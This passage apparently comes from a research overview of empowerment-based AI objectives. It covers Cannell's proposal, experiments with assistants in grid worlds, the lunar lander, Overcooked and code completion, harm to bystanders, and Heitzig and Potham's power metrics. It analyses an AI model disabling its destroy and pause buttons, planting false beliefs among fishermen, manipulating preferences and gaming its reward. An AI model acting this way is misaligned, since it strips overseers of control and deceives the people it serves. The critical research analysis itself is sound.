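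The match with Asimov's laws is loose. If a robot responds to each of a person's four gestures with a different movement, transfer empowerment is 2 bits, even if the robot reliably does the opposite of what each gesture means. A painful injury that left someone's abilities intact would not lower their empowerment. Asimov's laws also have a strict order, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough gain for the robot can outweigh a loss for the person. Salge and Polani don't claim to offer a complete ethics, and they treat the three quantities as secondary to whatever job the robot has.

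### Cannell's argument

In 2022 Jacob Cannell made a more ambitious case, in which human empowerment would be most of what a very capable AI needs as a goal. His argument has four premises:

1. A function that scores possible futures can roughly represent what a person wants, although nobody knows the function and it changes over time.
2. If the person cares enough about the distant future, very different functions recommend the same early steps, such as staying alive, learning, and gaining resources.
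3. An AI that increases the person's future options therefore does nearly what it would do if it knew the long-term part of the function.
4. Options can be measured without knowing the function.

He concludes that an AI should use empowerment for the long term and a learned model of human values for the short term. He thinks a learned model alone would be risky because its errors would compound as people's values changed. An AI that is very uncertain about what people will want later should keep many possibilities open for them.

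The second premise applies the idea behind Turner and colleagues' POWER to a person instead of an AI. Suppose someone will want to enter one of eight locked rooms, and the AI has no idea which. Each door it unlocks adds one eighth to the chance that the person gets what they want. Unlocking all eight also gives the person 3 bits of empowerment, so the AI should unlock every door whether its goal is to give the person what they want or to empower them. The two goals conflict when the person has chosen a room whose door will lock behind them, because an AI that aims to preserve their options should keep them out of it.

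### Wanting things other than options

The third premise is doubtful because people want some things, such as fun and relief from suffering, for their own sake, whether or not they gain more options. If a treatment relieved someone's chronic pain without changing what they could do, it would add nothing to their empowerment. Cannell replied that drives such as curiosity, fun and social status derive from empowerment. As one critic pointed out, this could mean either that evolution produced these drives because they tended to bring power, or that people really want power and pursue fun only as a means to it. Cannell mostly meant the first. That claim is plausible, but an AI that served the evolutionary purpose of a desire could still frustrate the desire.

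Some evidence suggests that people value control. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This supports giving empowerment some weight but doesn't show that empowerment is all people want.

Cannell also expects the values furthest from empowerment to be the least stable, so he worries less about losing them. His critic answered that these values decide what people do with their power, and that people care how their values change. An AI that gathers resources on Monday and gives them to someone on Tuesday has done them a favour, but an AI that spends Monday making them hungrier for power has not, even if they later acquire just as many resources. Cannell replied that an AI far more capable than people could produce the wealth more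 effectively by itself. Manipulation might then be unnecessary, but it still wouldn't lower the AI's score.

The formula also affects how much the objective encourages manipulation. An AI can't raise Klyubin's capacity just by changing what a person wants, but it can raise effective empowerment that way. Someone who always walks home through the park gets no effective empowerment from the fork in the path. An assistant could raise that to 1 bit by making them indifferent between the two routes, so that they take each half the time.

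### Spending options and giving them up

Options are often useful only because people can give them up for something they want. Suppose an AI values a person's options ten years ahead, and the person has £100 that could earn 5% a year. The money will be worth £163 in ten years if they save it and nothing if they spend it on dinner. The AI will face the same comparison every year, so it will never recommend the dinner.

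Cannell accepts that maximising long-term empowerment favours saving, but he argues that much apparent spending is really exchange. Dinner with friends turns money into social influence, and a trip in a submarine brings knowledge and a good story. He counts an expensive meal eaten alone as a real conflict. He would handle such cases with the learned model of short-term values, or by making the AI discount the future about as much as people do. A critic replied that it is hard to say where the short term ends, because too short a horizon makes the AI short-sighted and too long a horizon makes it hoard. The learned model would also have to weigh a good evening against the savings it costs, which is the kind of judgement empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

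Some choices reduce a person's options for years or permanently. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family who decide to have a child and then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might have a reason to prevent them from having the child, even though nobody would want it to.

Cannell's critics raised the harder case of a person who has lived a full life for centuries and decides to end it. Cannell agreed that an AI devoted only to empowering that person would oppose the decision, and he counted this in its favour. He argued that suicidal wishes come from suffering, and that most people would rather have the suffering removed. He imagined a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a tumour, and whose earlier self would clearly have wanted the AI to step in. This argument is convincing about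 illness, but it doesn't settle what an AI should do when someone who is well makes a considered decision to die. It also doesn't help with ordinary decisions such as having a child.

The same critic argued that if people must negotiate with or overpower an AI to get something they may validly want, its designers still face the older problem of making AI systems accept correction. Cannell answered that people would have nothing to negotiate, because the AI would want to hand power over. But an AI with this objective would also want people to keep that power, and the disagreement is about people who don't want to keep it.

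### Protecting people from mistakes

A fence at the top of the stairs protects a child by removing an option. Suppose the child can arrange some toys in 1,024 ways, which gives 10 bits of empowerment. Without the fence, the child could also jump down the stairs. This 1,025th outcome raises empowerment very slightly, so an AI maximizing empowerment should remove the fence. This calculation is wrong because capacity is a maximum over everything the child could do, and a perfect chooser never falls by mistake. Suppose instead that without the fence there is a 20% chance of an accidental fall that ends the game whatever the child was trying to do. Empowerment without the fence is then 8 bits, so the fence adds 2 bits.

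Critics concluded that the AI would need a model of human irrationality, which they consider one of the hardest parts of making AI do what people want. Cannell disagreed, arguing that the AI should calculate the child's empowerment with its own, more accurate model of the world, and that this is enough to justify the fence. He is right that the AI shouldn't rely on the child's beliefs. If it relied on people's beliefs, it could raise their empowerment scores by lying to them, for example by telling a prisoner that a useless lever opens the door.

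But the 20% in the example is a prediction about how often this child makes mistakes, so the AI does need some model of the child. It also has to decide which falls are accidents and which are choices. That is easy to decide for a toddler, but people may disagree when an adult climbs mountains or takes out a large loan.

The fourth premise has a similar weakness, because someone must decide which outcomes count as different. If a host cuts an apple into eight pieces, a guest can take or leave each one. This gives 8 bits, whereas taking or leaving the whole apple gives 1 bit. Yet the guest can no longer have a whole apple. Whether cutting it was helpful depends on what the guest wants to do with it, which can't be learned from a count of outcomes.

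### Assistance via Empowerment

The experiments began with much simpler assistants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment, trained assistants with the reward

R = R(original) + c × E(human)

The first term covers anything the assistant should do besides empowering the person, such as avoiding collisions. E(human) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets the weight of that estimate.

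In their first test, a simple program played the part of a person trying to reach a goal on a grid. Blocks that were too heavy for it to move trapped it in a corner or in the centre, and the assistant could move them without knowing where the goal was. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference, in which an assistant guesses the goal from the person's moves. The averages below leave out failed attempts:

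| Assistant's method | Corner: success (%) | Corner: average steps | Centre: success (%) | Centre: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one correct | 100 | 4.35 | 100 | 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92 | 4.51 | 55 | 3.30 |
| Infers goal from all squares | 90 | 4.35 | 50 | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100 | 5.24 | 100 | 4.80 |
| Variance in place of empowerment | 99 | 8.79 | 100 | 6.71 |

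Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away. However, maximising empowerment was slower, and goal inference worked better when a short list of possible goals included the right one.

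This test stayed fairly close to the original definition of empowerment. Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. Because actions were reliable, the main approximation was the sampling. However, the test used a program that always headed straight for its goal in place of a human.

### The lunar lander

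Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must use three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's commands. It observed the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with a copilot that also received the empowerment reward. The second copilot tended to slow and steady the craft.

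Players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some players said the extra stability reduced their control over the side thrusters.

The reward in this test was only loosely related to empowerment. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the program simulated ten random command sequences and measured the variance of the lander's final position. Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, whereas empowerment depends on how many there are. Two outcomes 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres and give 1 bit of empowerment, while 100 outcomes spread evenly over one metre have a variance of about 0.08 square metres and give 6.64 bits. Variance also includes movement that nobody controls.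 Because the player and copilot shared the lander, the program measured what the craft could do rather than what the player could do with it.

The copilot's original reward also depended on a human goal, landing at the right place, and the empowerment term had a weight of only 0.001. When Du and colleagues set the weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

One of Cannell's critics took the lander's hovering as evidence that human empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell thought the game was too short. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would leave the pilot with the most options. He is probably right about that case, but an assistant that lands only to avoid a crash still isn't doing what the pilot asked.

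### Effective empowerment in a simulated kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes Empowerment via Successor Representations, a method that rewards the assistant for the person's effective empowerment. It estimates this empowerment with a pair of networks, much as Song and colleagues later did for language-model agents. The assistant tries to raise the sum of the person's empowerment over time, so it can accept the person having little influence now if this gives them more later.

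The paper also gives a formula for the minimum that effective empowerment sets for average reward. For a person who tends to choose better actions more often,

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward, e is 2.718 and β measures how consistently they choose the better action. Besides uniformly spread goals, the result requires a sufficiently long horizon and a world in which the person can eventually reach every state. J is an average over all these goals, so the guarantee doesn't protect the goal of any particular person.

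On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than theirs but ended with a similar reward. With five or more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The next test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a program that imitates human players. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

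| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the player's reward | Variance method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. This made the player's action more consequential, but filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner.

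These experiments tested effective empowerment more directly than the lander task did, though they relied on neural network estimates of it and on simulated people. The paper warns that real people may behave differently, and that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could game the reward. It also assumes there is only one person to help, but an assistant that empowers its user can disempower a bystander, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows.

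### Training a language model to leave decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied the idea to programming assistants. Many of these suggest the next few lines of code as the programmer types. A long suggestion can save time, but it may also contain a wrong guess that the programmer has to find and correct. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the obvious part and then stop:

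1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate the surprisal of the text after the cut, adding one token at a time.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total surprisal is below a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The first three together have a probability of 91%, or 0.13 bits of surprisal. Adding the fourth lowers the probability to 55% and raises the surprisal to 0.87 bits. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, equivalent to a probability of 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

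Predictable text has low effective empowerment, so an assistant that writes it brings the person sooner to a point where their choice matters. If the later state is the whole program and nobody deletes anything, that state always contains the token, so the mutual information between the two equals the token's entropy, and empowerment amounts to unpredictability. A programmer who is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result" has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as one who is equally likely to choose either of two quite different algorithms.

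In practice, the method replaces even this entropy with the surprisal of the single continuation the writer chose, and it takes the probabilities from a language model instead of the person. It also never checks whether the person's later choices have more influence. It keeps only the original definition's idea that people should make the less predictable choices.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

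In the simulated test, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to ten tokens of its own. A Gemma model had also written the solutions on which the assistants trained, so the data contained no human code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* compares Empower with training on the next 20 tokens regardless of how predictable they are, and with several other methods. These are the percentages of problems solved:

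| Assistant model | Empower | Next 20 tokens | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

The improvement was large and similar for all three models, but it varied more among them when a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the programmer. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the success rate was 21.8% for Empower and 19.8% for the untrained model limited to ten tokens, a difference about the size of the standard error. The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so they show that Empower was a better assistant than the others, but not how much any assistant helped.

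The 2025 version of the abstract claims an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. In the detailed results, the average improvements over training on the next 20 tokens are about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only the pairing of the two Llama models comes close to 192%, at 191%. The ICML abstract omits the 192% figure.

The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and participants didn't know which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower at a threshold of 4 bits, and the other was the original model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

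Of the 18 participants, 78% chose Empower as the assistant they would most enjoy using in practice (p = 0.015). If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5% of the time. Participants also accepted Empower's suggestions 31% more often (8.08%, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant) and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (an average of 9.6, compared with 12.9). Empower's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61% of participants, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

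It is less clear that empowerment explains the preference. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other assistant made 333, averaging 82. Participants may have liked being interrupted less. A fairer comparison would have used an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions at points chosen some other way. On these averages, participants accepted only about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that Empower wrote more of their code. The published results cover participants' preferences and edits, but not whether they solved more of the problem or had more influence over the finished program.

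## Empowerment with several people and imperfect choosers

Klyubin's formula for empowerment covers a single agent and assumes that it uses its options perfectly. A programming assistant usually works for one person at a time, but a robot that helps a nurse also moves among patients, visitors and other staff, and giving the nurse more options may leave the others with fewer. People also make mistakes, so extra options don't always help them get what they want.

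### What happens to bystanders

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help the user. The user and bystander walk towards their own goals and don't compete, since neither one's reward depends on the other's. In one hand-made layout, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box, which helped the user and shut out the bystander. It did this whether it maximised an estimate of the user's effective empowerment or one of three simpler measures, including the variance that Du and colleagues used. The assistant didn't know how the user would behave, so Yang and colleagues calculated the estimate as if the user moved at random.

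The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, covers 400 random layouts on 5-by-5 grids. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment, discounted and added up over time, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, for which Yang and colleagues used one that acts at random. This makes some cases of disempowerment milder than the word suggests. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, although the bystander would have been no better off with no assistant.

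The program estimated each person's empowerment over three steps. It tried each possible first move, let everyone move at random for the other two steps, and measured how much information the first move gave about the person's final position. For someone who can move in four directions on an open floor, this gives 0.62 bits. Klyubin's three-step empowerment would be 4 bits, because a person who chose every step could reach any of 16 cells. The estimate therefore measures the influence of one step, which is much less than the influence a person could have by planning all three.

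Yang and colleagues compared two objectives at four levels of capability, with 100 layouts for each level. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment. The other used goal inference, so its reward depended on the user reaching a particular goal. (According to an appendix, this assistant could observe the goal, so it may not have had to infer anything.) These are the percentages of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

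| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment (%) | Infers user's goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and push boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Walk, push and pull boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box without being on the grid | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

Empowerment had lower rates in every row, though the differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. These figures therefore don't show that it is the worse objective. Neither objective includes the bystander, so both assistants harmed the bystander whenever doing so helped the user. One kind of harm occurred only with empowerment. An assistant that could push but not pull boxes sometimes stood on the bystander's goal until the episode ended. An assistant serving a particular goal had less reason to stop there.

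Harm sometimes fell when the assistant became more capable. When the empowerment assistant no longer had to walk, its rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to pick one that blocks someone else.

The ability to freeze the bystander raised the rate for the goal-inference assistant from 58% to 96%. The rate for the empowerment assistant went from 31% to 27%, a change well within sampling error. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander will wander at random, so the assistant plans around this and has less reason to stop it. The reference may also have contributed, because a random assistant with the same ability would presumably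 freeze the bystander now and then, which lowers the standard that a trained assistant has to meet.

The rates depend heavily on the layouts. The program that generated them boxed the user in at the start and put the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the assistant always had something to move. In another set of 110 layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal, the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The experiments show that this harm can arise without competition between people, but they don't measure how often it would arise in a home or a hospital.

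### Adding the bystander's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), by Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues, had already used joint empowerment to make agents in a team respond to one another. They added it to an ordinary task reward and relied on that reward to select the useful reactions, because empowerment favours any reliable reaction, good or bad.

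Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum without a task reward. Compared with an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell. Whether this is a fault depends on whom the assistant should serve, which they leave open. They gave both people equal weight and note that the theory doesn't determine what the weights should be. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each can do.

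Adding up bits also lets one person's gain outweigh another's total loss. If the user goes from 10 bits to 13 while the bystander goes from 2 bits to none, the sum rises by 1 bit. An assistant maximizing the sum would therefore leave the bystander with no choice in order to give more options to a user who already has about a thousand.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure that counts the goals a person could attain, given the mistakes they are likely to make. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revises the measure and derives most of the formulas from a list of desired properties. The AI needs a set of goals that people might have and a model of how someone with each goal would behave, but it never tries to learn what anyone wants.

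A goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it. A person's capability to attain a goal from state s is

C(s) = 1 if the goal is already attained, and otherwise γ × average of C(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If the world reaches a final state without the person attaining the goal, C is 0. The average is over what happens when the person pursues this goal in their usual imperfect way, other people pursue whatever goals they might have, and the AI follows its own policy. C is therefore the probability of success, reduced a little for each step of delay. If someone has a 90% chance of reaching a goal in two steps and γ is 0.99, C is 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88.

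A person's individual power, in bits, combines these capabilities over all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a few reliable goals count for more than many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. If we ignore delay, a person who can choose any of four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, the same as their empowerment. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the person has 0 bits of power. The button that sends someone to one of 1,000 rooms at random gives them no empowerment, but their power is negative, about −10 bits, because chance alone determines the room.

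Cannell's critics thought an empowering AI would need a model of human irrationality. Here that model is an explicit part of the calculation, so the AI can treat a fence at the top of the stairs as an improvement. Someone still has to supply the model. In the 2025 version, it included the assumption that people expect the AI to do the worst thing its promises allow. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to make the AI commit itself to predictable behaviour, not because it is realistic.

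### The best size for a menu

Suppose a person chooses from k options, each of which leads to a different goal. A common model of imperfect choice gives the intended option a probability of

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, the choice is random. Each new option adds a goal but also adds a way to go wrong, and power is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

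With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is e² − 1 = 6.4, so about six options:

| Options | Chance of picking the intended one (%) | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 7 | 55 | 1.09 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7 | −1.05 | 6.64 |

An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, whereas Heitzig and Potham's would stop at six. This seems an improvement, but the number depends heavily on the assumptions. The best menu would have about 147 options if β were 5, and three if β were 2 and ζ were 3. The model also treats every wrong option as equally tempting. People can find one book among a million in a library because the catalogue is well organised, so the best number of options also depends on how the AI presents them.

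### Combining several people's power

Heitzig and Potham don't simply add up people's bits. Their aggregate power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the strength of inequality aversion. When one person has much less power than the others, that person's term dominates the sum. With ξ = 1, a user with 10 bits and a bystander with 2 have an aggregate power of 1.99 bits. If the user rises to 13 and the bystander falls to 0, the aggregate falls to almost exactly 0, although the simple sum would have gone up.

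In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. At this setting, no gain to one other person who also starts with 1 bit can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. But if two others both rise from 1 bit to 3, the aggregate increases even though the third person has lost their last choice. Protecting one person against gains to everyone else alive would require a ξ of about 33.

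The formula also has the odd consequence that adding people can lower aggregate power. One person with 10 bits has an aggregate power of 10 bits, while 1,024 people with 10 bits each have an aggregate of 0. Heitzig and Potham mention that population ethics will raise difficulties in very large settings. This difficulty follows directly from their requirement that adding an all-powerful person should leave the aggregate unchanged, because adding anyone less powerful must then lower it. An AI maximizing the aggregate would therefore have a reason to prevent births if it could influence them.

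### Predicted behaviour

The final objective also takes the future into account:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Pₜ is the aggregate power t steps from now, and E is the average over possible futures. The AI favours actions with higher expected aggregate power but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham use toy models to derive several ways in which it would differ from an AI that maximised empowerment.

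One difference is that it would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. Their capability to get what they want is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice makes it slightly lower than asking once, because of the delay and the risk of a mistaken answer. The AI eventually obeys, since a goal it would always block doesn't count as attainable. This is an advantage over Cannell's proposal, in which the AI might never let a person close a door behind them. However, the proof assumes that the AI has already bound itself to obey after a fixed number of confirmations and that its objective includes only people's present power.

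They also expect the AI to make binding commitments, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond. It should tend to follow social norms and usually share resources equally. It would offer someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought the person probably wouldn't use them.

Other predictions are less welcome. The AI might allow or cause people to hold false beliefs about each other. For example, fishermen who expect their neighbours to overfish may overfish too, so the AI could increase everyone's power by persuading each fisherman that the others are holding back. It might also acquire more power for itself than it gives to people, by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham say that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. But this assumes that the measure is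 right, which is the point in dispute.

The AI's treatment of its own off switch is more worrying. In the model, a person has a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. A working pause button gives the person one more bit of power, but they lose the AI's help while it is paused. Destroying the AI ends its help for good. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if the person is likely to press it often or would lose too much help.

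In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI accepts the pause button if it expects the person to press the button in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps. That threshold seems far too high, because the proof uses y^(−ξη) as the penalty for low power, where y is the number of bits, but the definition of L gives 2^(−ξηy). With the correct penalty and ξ = η = 1, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000 steps, and it roughly halves with each extra bit of help.

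An AI with this objective would therefore resist interruption more strongly the more useful it believed itself to be. People are most likely to want to stop an AI when its model of the world is wrong, and the AI would use that same model to estimate how useful it was. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will fail or become corrupted. This might give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, but their analysis of the buttons doesn't include the assumption.

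The experimental evidence so far is slight. In a 2025 experiment, a simulated robot was trained to increase one person's power on a small grid where a locked door blocked the way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have had much the same reason to open the door. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test the protection for bystanders.

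### The values in the formula

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would apply to any agent without a choice of task. The new objective requires many choices, and Heitzig and Potham openly call several of its parameters normative:

| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| γ | How much less a goal counts if it takes longer to attain |
| ζ | How far reliable goals count for more than numerous ones |
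| ξ | How strongly to protect the people with least power |
| γᵣ | How much people's future power matters compared with their present power |
| η | How evenly power should be spread over time |
| ρ | How much to avoid uncertain futures |
| βᵣ | How hard the AI should maximise |
| Set of goals | Which things a person might want, and how finely to divide them |
| Set of people | Whose power counts |

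The set of goals probably matters most. Each goal counts equally, so if every pattern of the 20 lamps is a separate goal, the panel still gives 20 bits and the lever that could flood the city gives 1. A designer could avoid this by listing goals that people plausibly care about, and Heitzig and Potham hope to extract such a list from language models. The list would contain a judgement about what matters to people in general, even if not about any particular person. They also consider making every possible state a goal, which removes the need for a list. But the result then depends on how the AI's model divides the world into states, which is the same problem as deciding which variables to include in an entropy.

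Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which an AI that always maximised the measure might drive to undesirable extremes. They therefore make the AI choose partly at random, with βᵣ setting how strongly it favours higher-scoring actions. In their experiment βᵣ was 5, which makes an action 32 times as likely as one that scores 1 bit lower. The randomness limits how strongly the AI optimises the measure, but it also means the AI sometimes takes actions it expects to reduce people's power.

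The objective is therefore neutral between the goals on its list, but not free of values. Plain empowerment also embodies value judgements, so this isn't a reason to prefer it. For instance, it gives bystanders no weight and assumes that people never err. Heitzig and Potham at least express their judgements as numbers that people can examine and dispute.

They also suggest using the measure as a constraint instead of a goal. The AI would help its user as usual, by working out what the user wants, but could take an action only if it didn't expect aggregate human power to fall in the long run. In Yang and colleagues' grids, this rule might stop an assistant from freezing a bystander without making it give up the user's goal whenever the bystander could gain a little more freedom. The rule would still depend on the choices in the table, but the AI would no longer have a reason to maximize the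 measure.

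## Variational free energy and the dark-room problem

Heitzig and Potham's objective requires a designer to make at least nine choices about what matters. An AI that minimised variational free energy instead might not need anyone to list goals or decide whose power counts, but someone would have to supply a model of the world, because the quantity can't be calculated without one. Variational free energy is central to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists, from a bacterium to a person, behaves as if it were minimising this quantity. Much of the argument about the principle concerns what the model has to contain.

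### Two kinds of free energy

In physics, the Helmholtz free energy of a system is

F = U − TS

where U is its internal energy, T its temperature and S its thermodynamic entropy. The unit is the joule. At a constant temperature, the fall in F is the most work that the system can do. The work that Jaynes's chemist could get from mixing two kinds of argon is such a fall, since the mixing raises S and leaves U unchanged.

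Variational free energy is a property of a belief. Suppose an agent observes o and wants to know its hidden cause, s. Its model gives a probability p(o,s) to each combination of the two, and its current belief gives each cause a probability q(s). Then

F = Σ q(s) [−log₂ p(o,s)] − H(q)

Variational free energy is measured here in bits. Like Helmholtz free energy, it is an average minus an entropy. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) says that the name comes from an analogy and that the concept is more general than a physical free energy.

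The shared form allows some mathematics to carry over. At a fixed temperature, U − TS is lowest when the probabilities of a system's states have their equilibrium values. The proof uses only the form of the expression, so it also shows that variational free energy is lowest when the agent's belief is correct, given its model. Researchers can borrow approximation methods from physics for the same reason.

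Variational free energy does not allow conclusions about heat or work. The quantity −log₂ p(o,s) depends on the agent's model, so it can change even when nothing outside the agent does. The second law of thermodynamics also doesn't make beliefs more accurate. Lowering surprisal doesn't normally produce work, so a laptop can't recharge its battery by improving its weather forecast. Boyd and colleagues' device does turn lower surprisal into work, but only because its energy levels encode its model.

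### The bound on surprisal

Variational free energy is useful because it can never be lower than the surprisal of the observation. The proof takes three steps:

1. The model's joint probability is p(o,s) = p(s|o) p(o), where p(s|o) is the correct belief about the cause after observing o.
2. Putting this into the formula gives F = D(q‖p(s|o)) − log₂ p(o). The first term is the KL divergence of the agent's belief from the correct one, and the second is the surprisal of o.
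3. KL divergence is never negative, so F is at least the surprisal, and equals it when the belief is correct.

Suppose an animal believes there is a 50% chance that food is nearby. A smell has an 80% chance of occurring when food is nearby and a 20% chance when it isn't. The probability of the smell is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit. If the animal notices the smell but keeps its 50/50 belief, its free energy is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 1.32 bits. Updating to the correct belief, an 80% chance of food, lowers its free energy to 1 bit, the same as the surprisal.

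*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* also gives free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence of the belief from the prior, the belief held before the observation. The table shows accuracy with its sign reversed, as the average surprisal of the smell under the animal's belief:

| Belief that food is near (%) | Complexity (bits) | Inaccuracy (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
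|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

An animal that ignores the smell does exactly as badly as one that becomes certain of food.

The animal could calculate the surprisal directly if there were only two possible causes. If each cause were a combination of 100 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, it would have to add up about 10³⁰ terms, but it could still estimate free energy from a sample of cases drawn from its own belief. Machine-learning researchers train models on the same bound with the sign reversed. Variational free energy is a well-defined and practical objective for fitting beliefs to data.

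However, no change of belief can bring the animal's free energy below 1 bit. To lower it further, the animal would have to change its model or observe something else. Friston extends the idea to action by letting the animal change what it observes.

### The free energy principle

Friston's argument starts from the fact that living things stay within narrow limits. A bird can fly somewhere cooler when the air warms up, while a snowflake melts. As Andrew Sims explains in *The Problems with Prediction* (2017), an organism that keeps to its usual states has sensations that are unsurprising in the long run, relative to a model built into its body and way of life. It can't calculate surprisal directly, but it can keep an upper bound on it low by changing its beliefs to fit its sensations, which is perception, or by changing its sensations to fit its beliefs, which is action.

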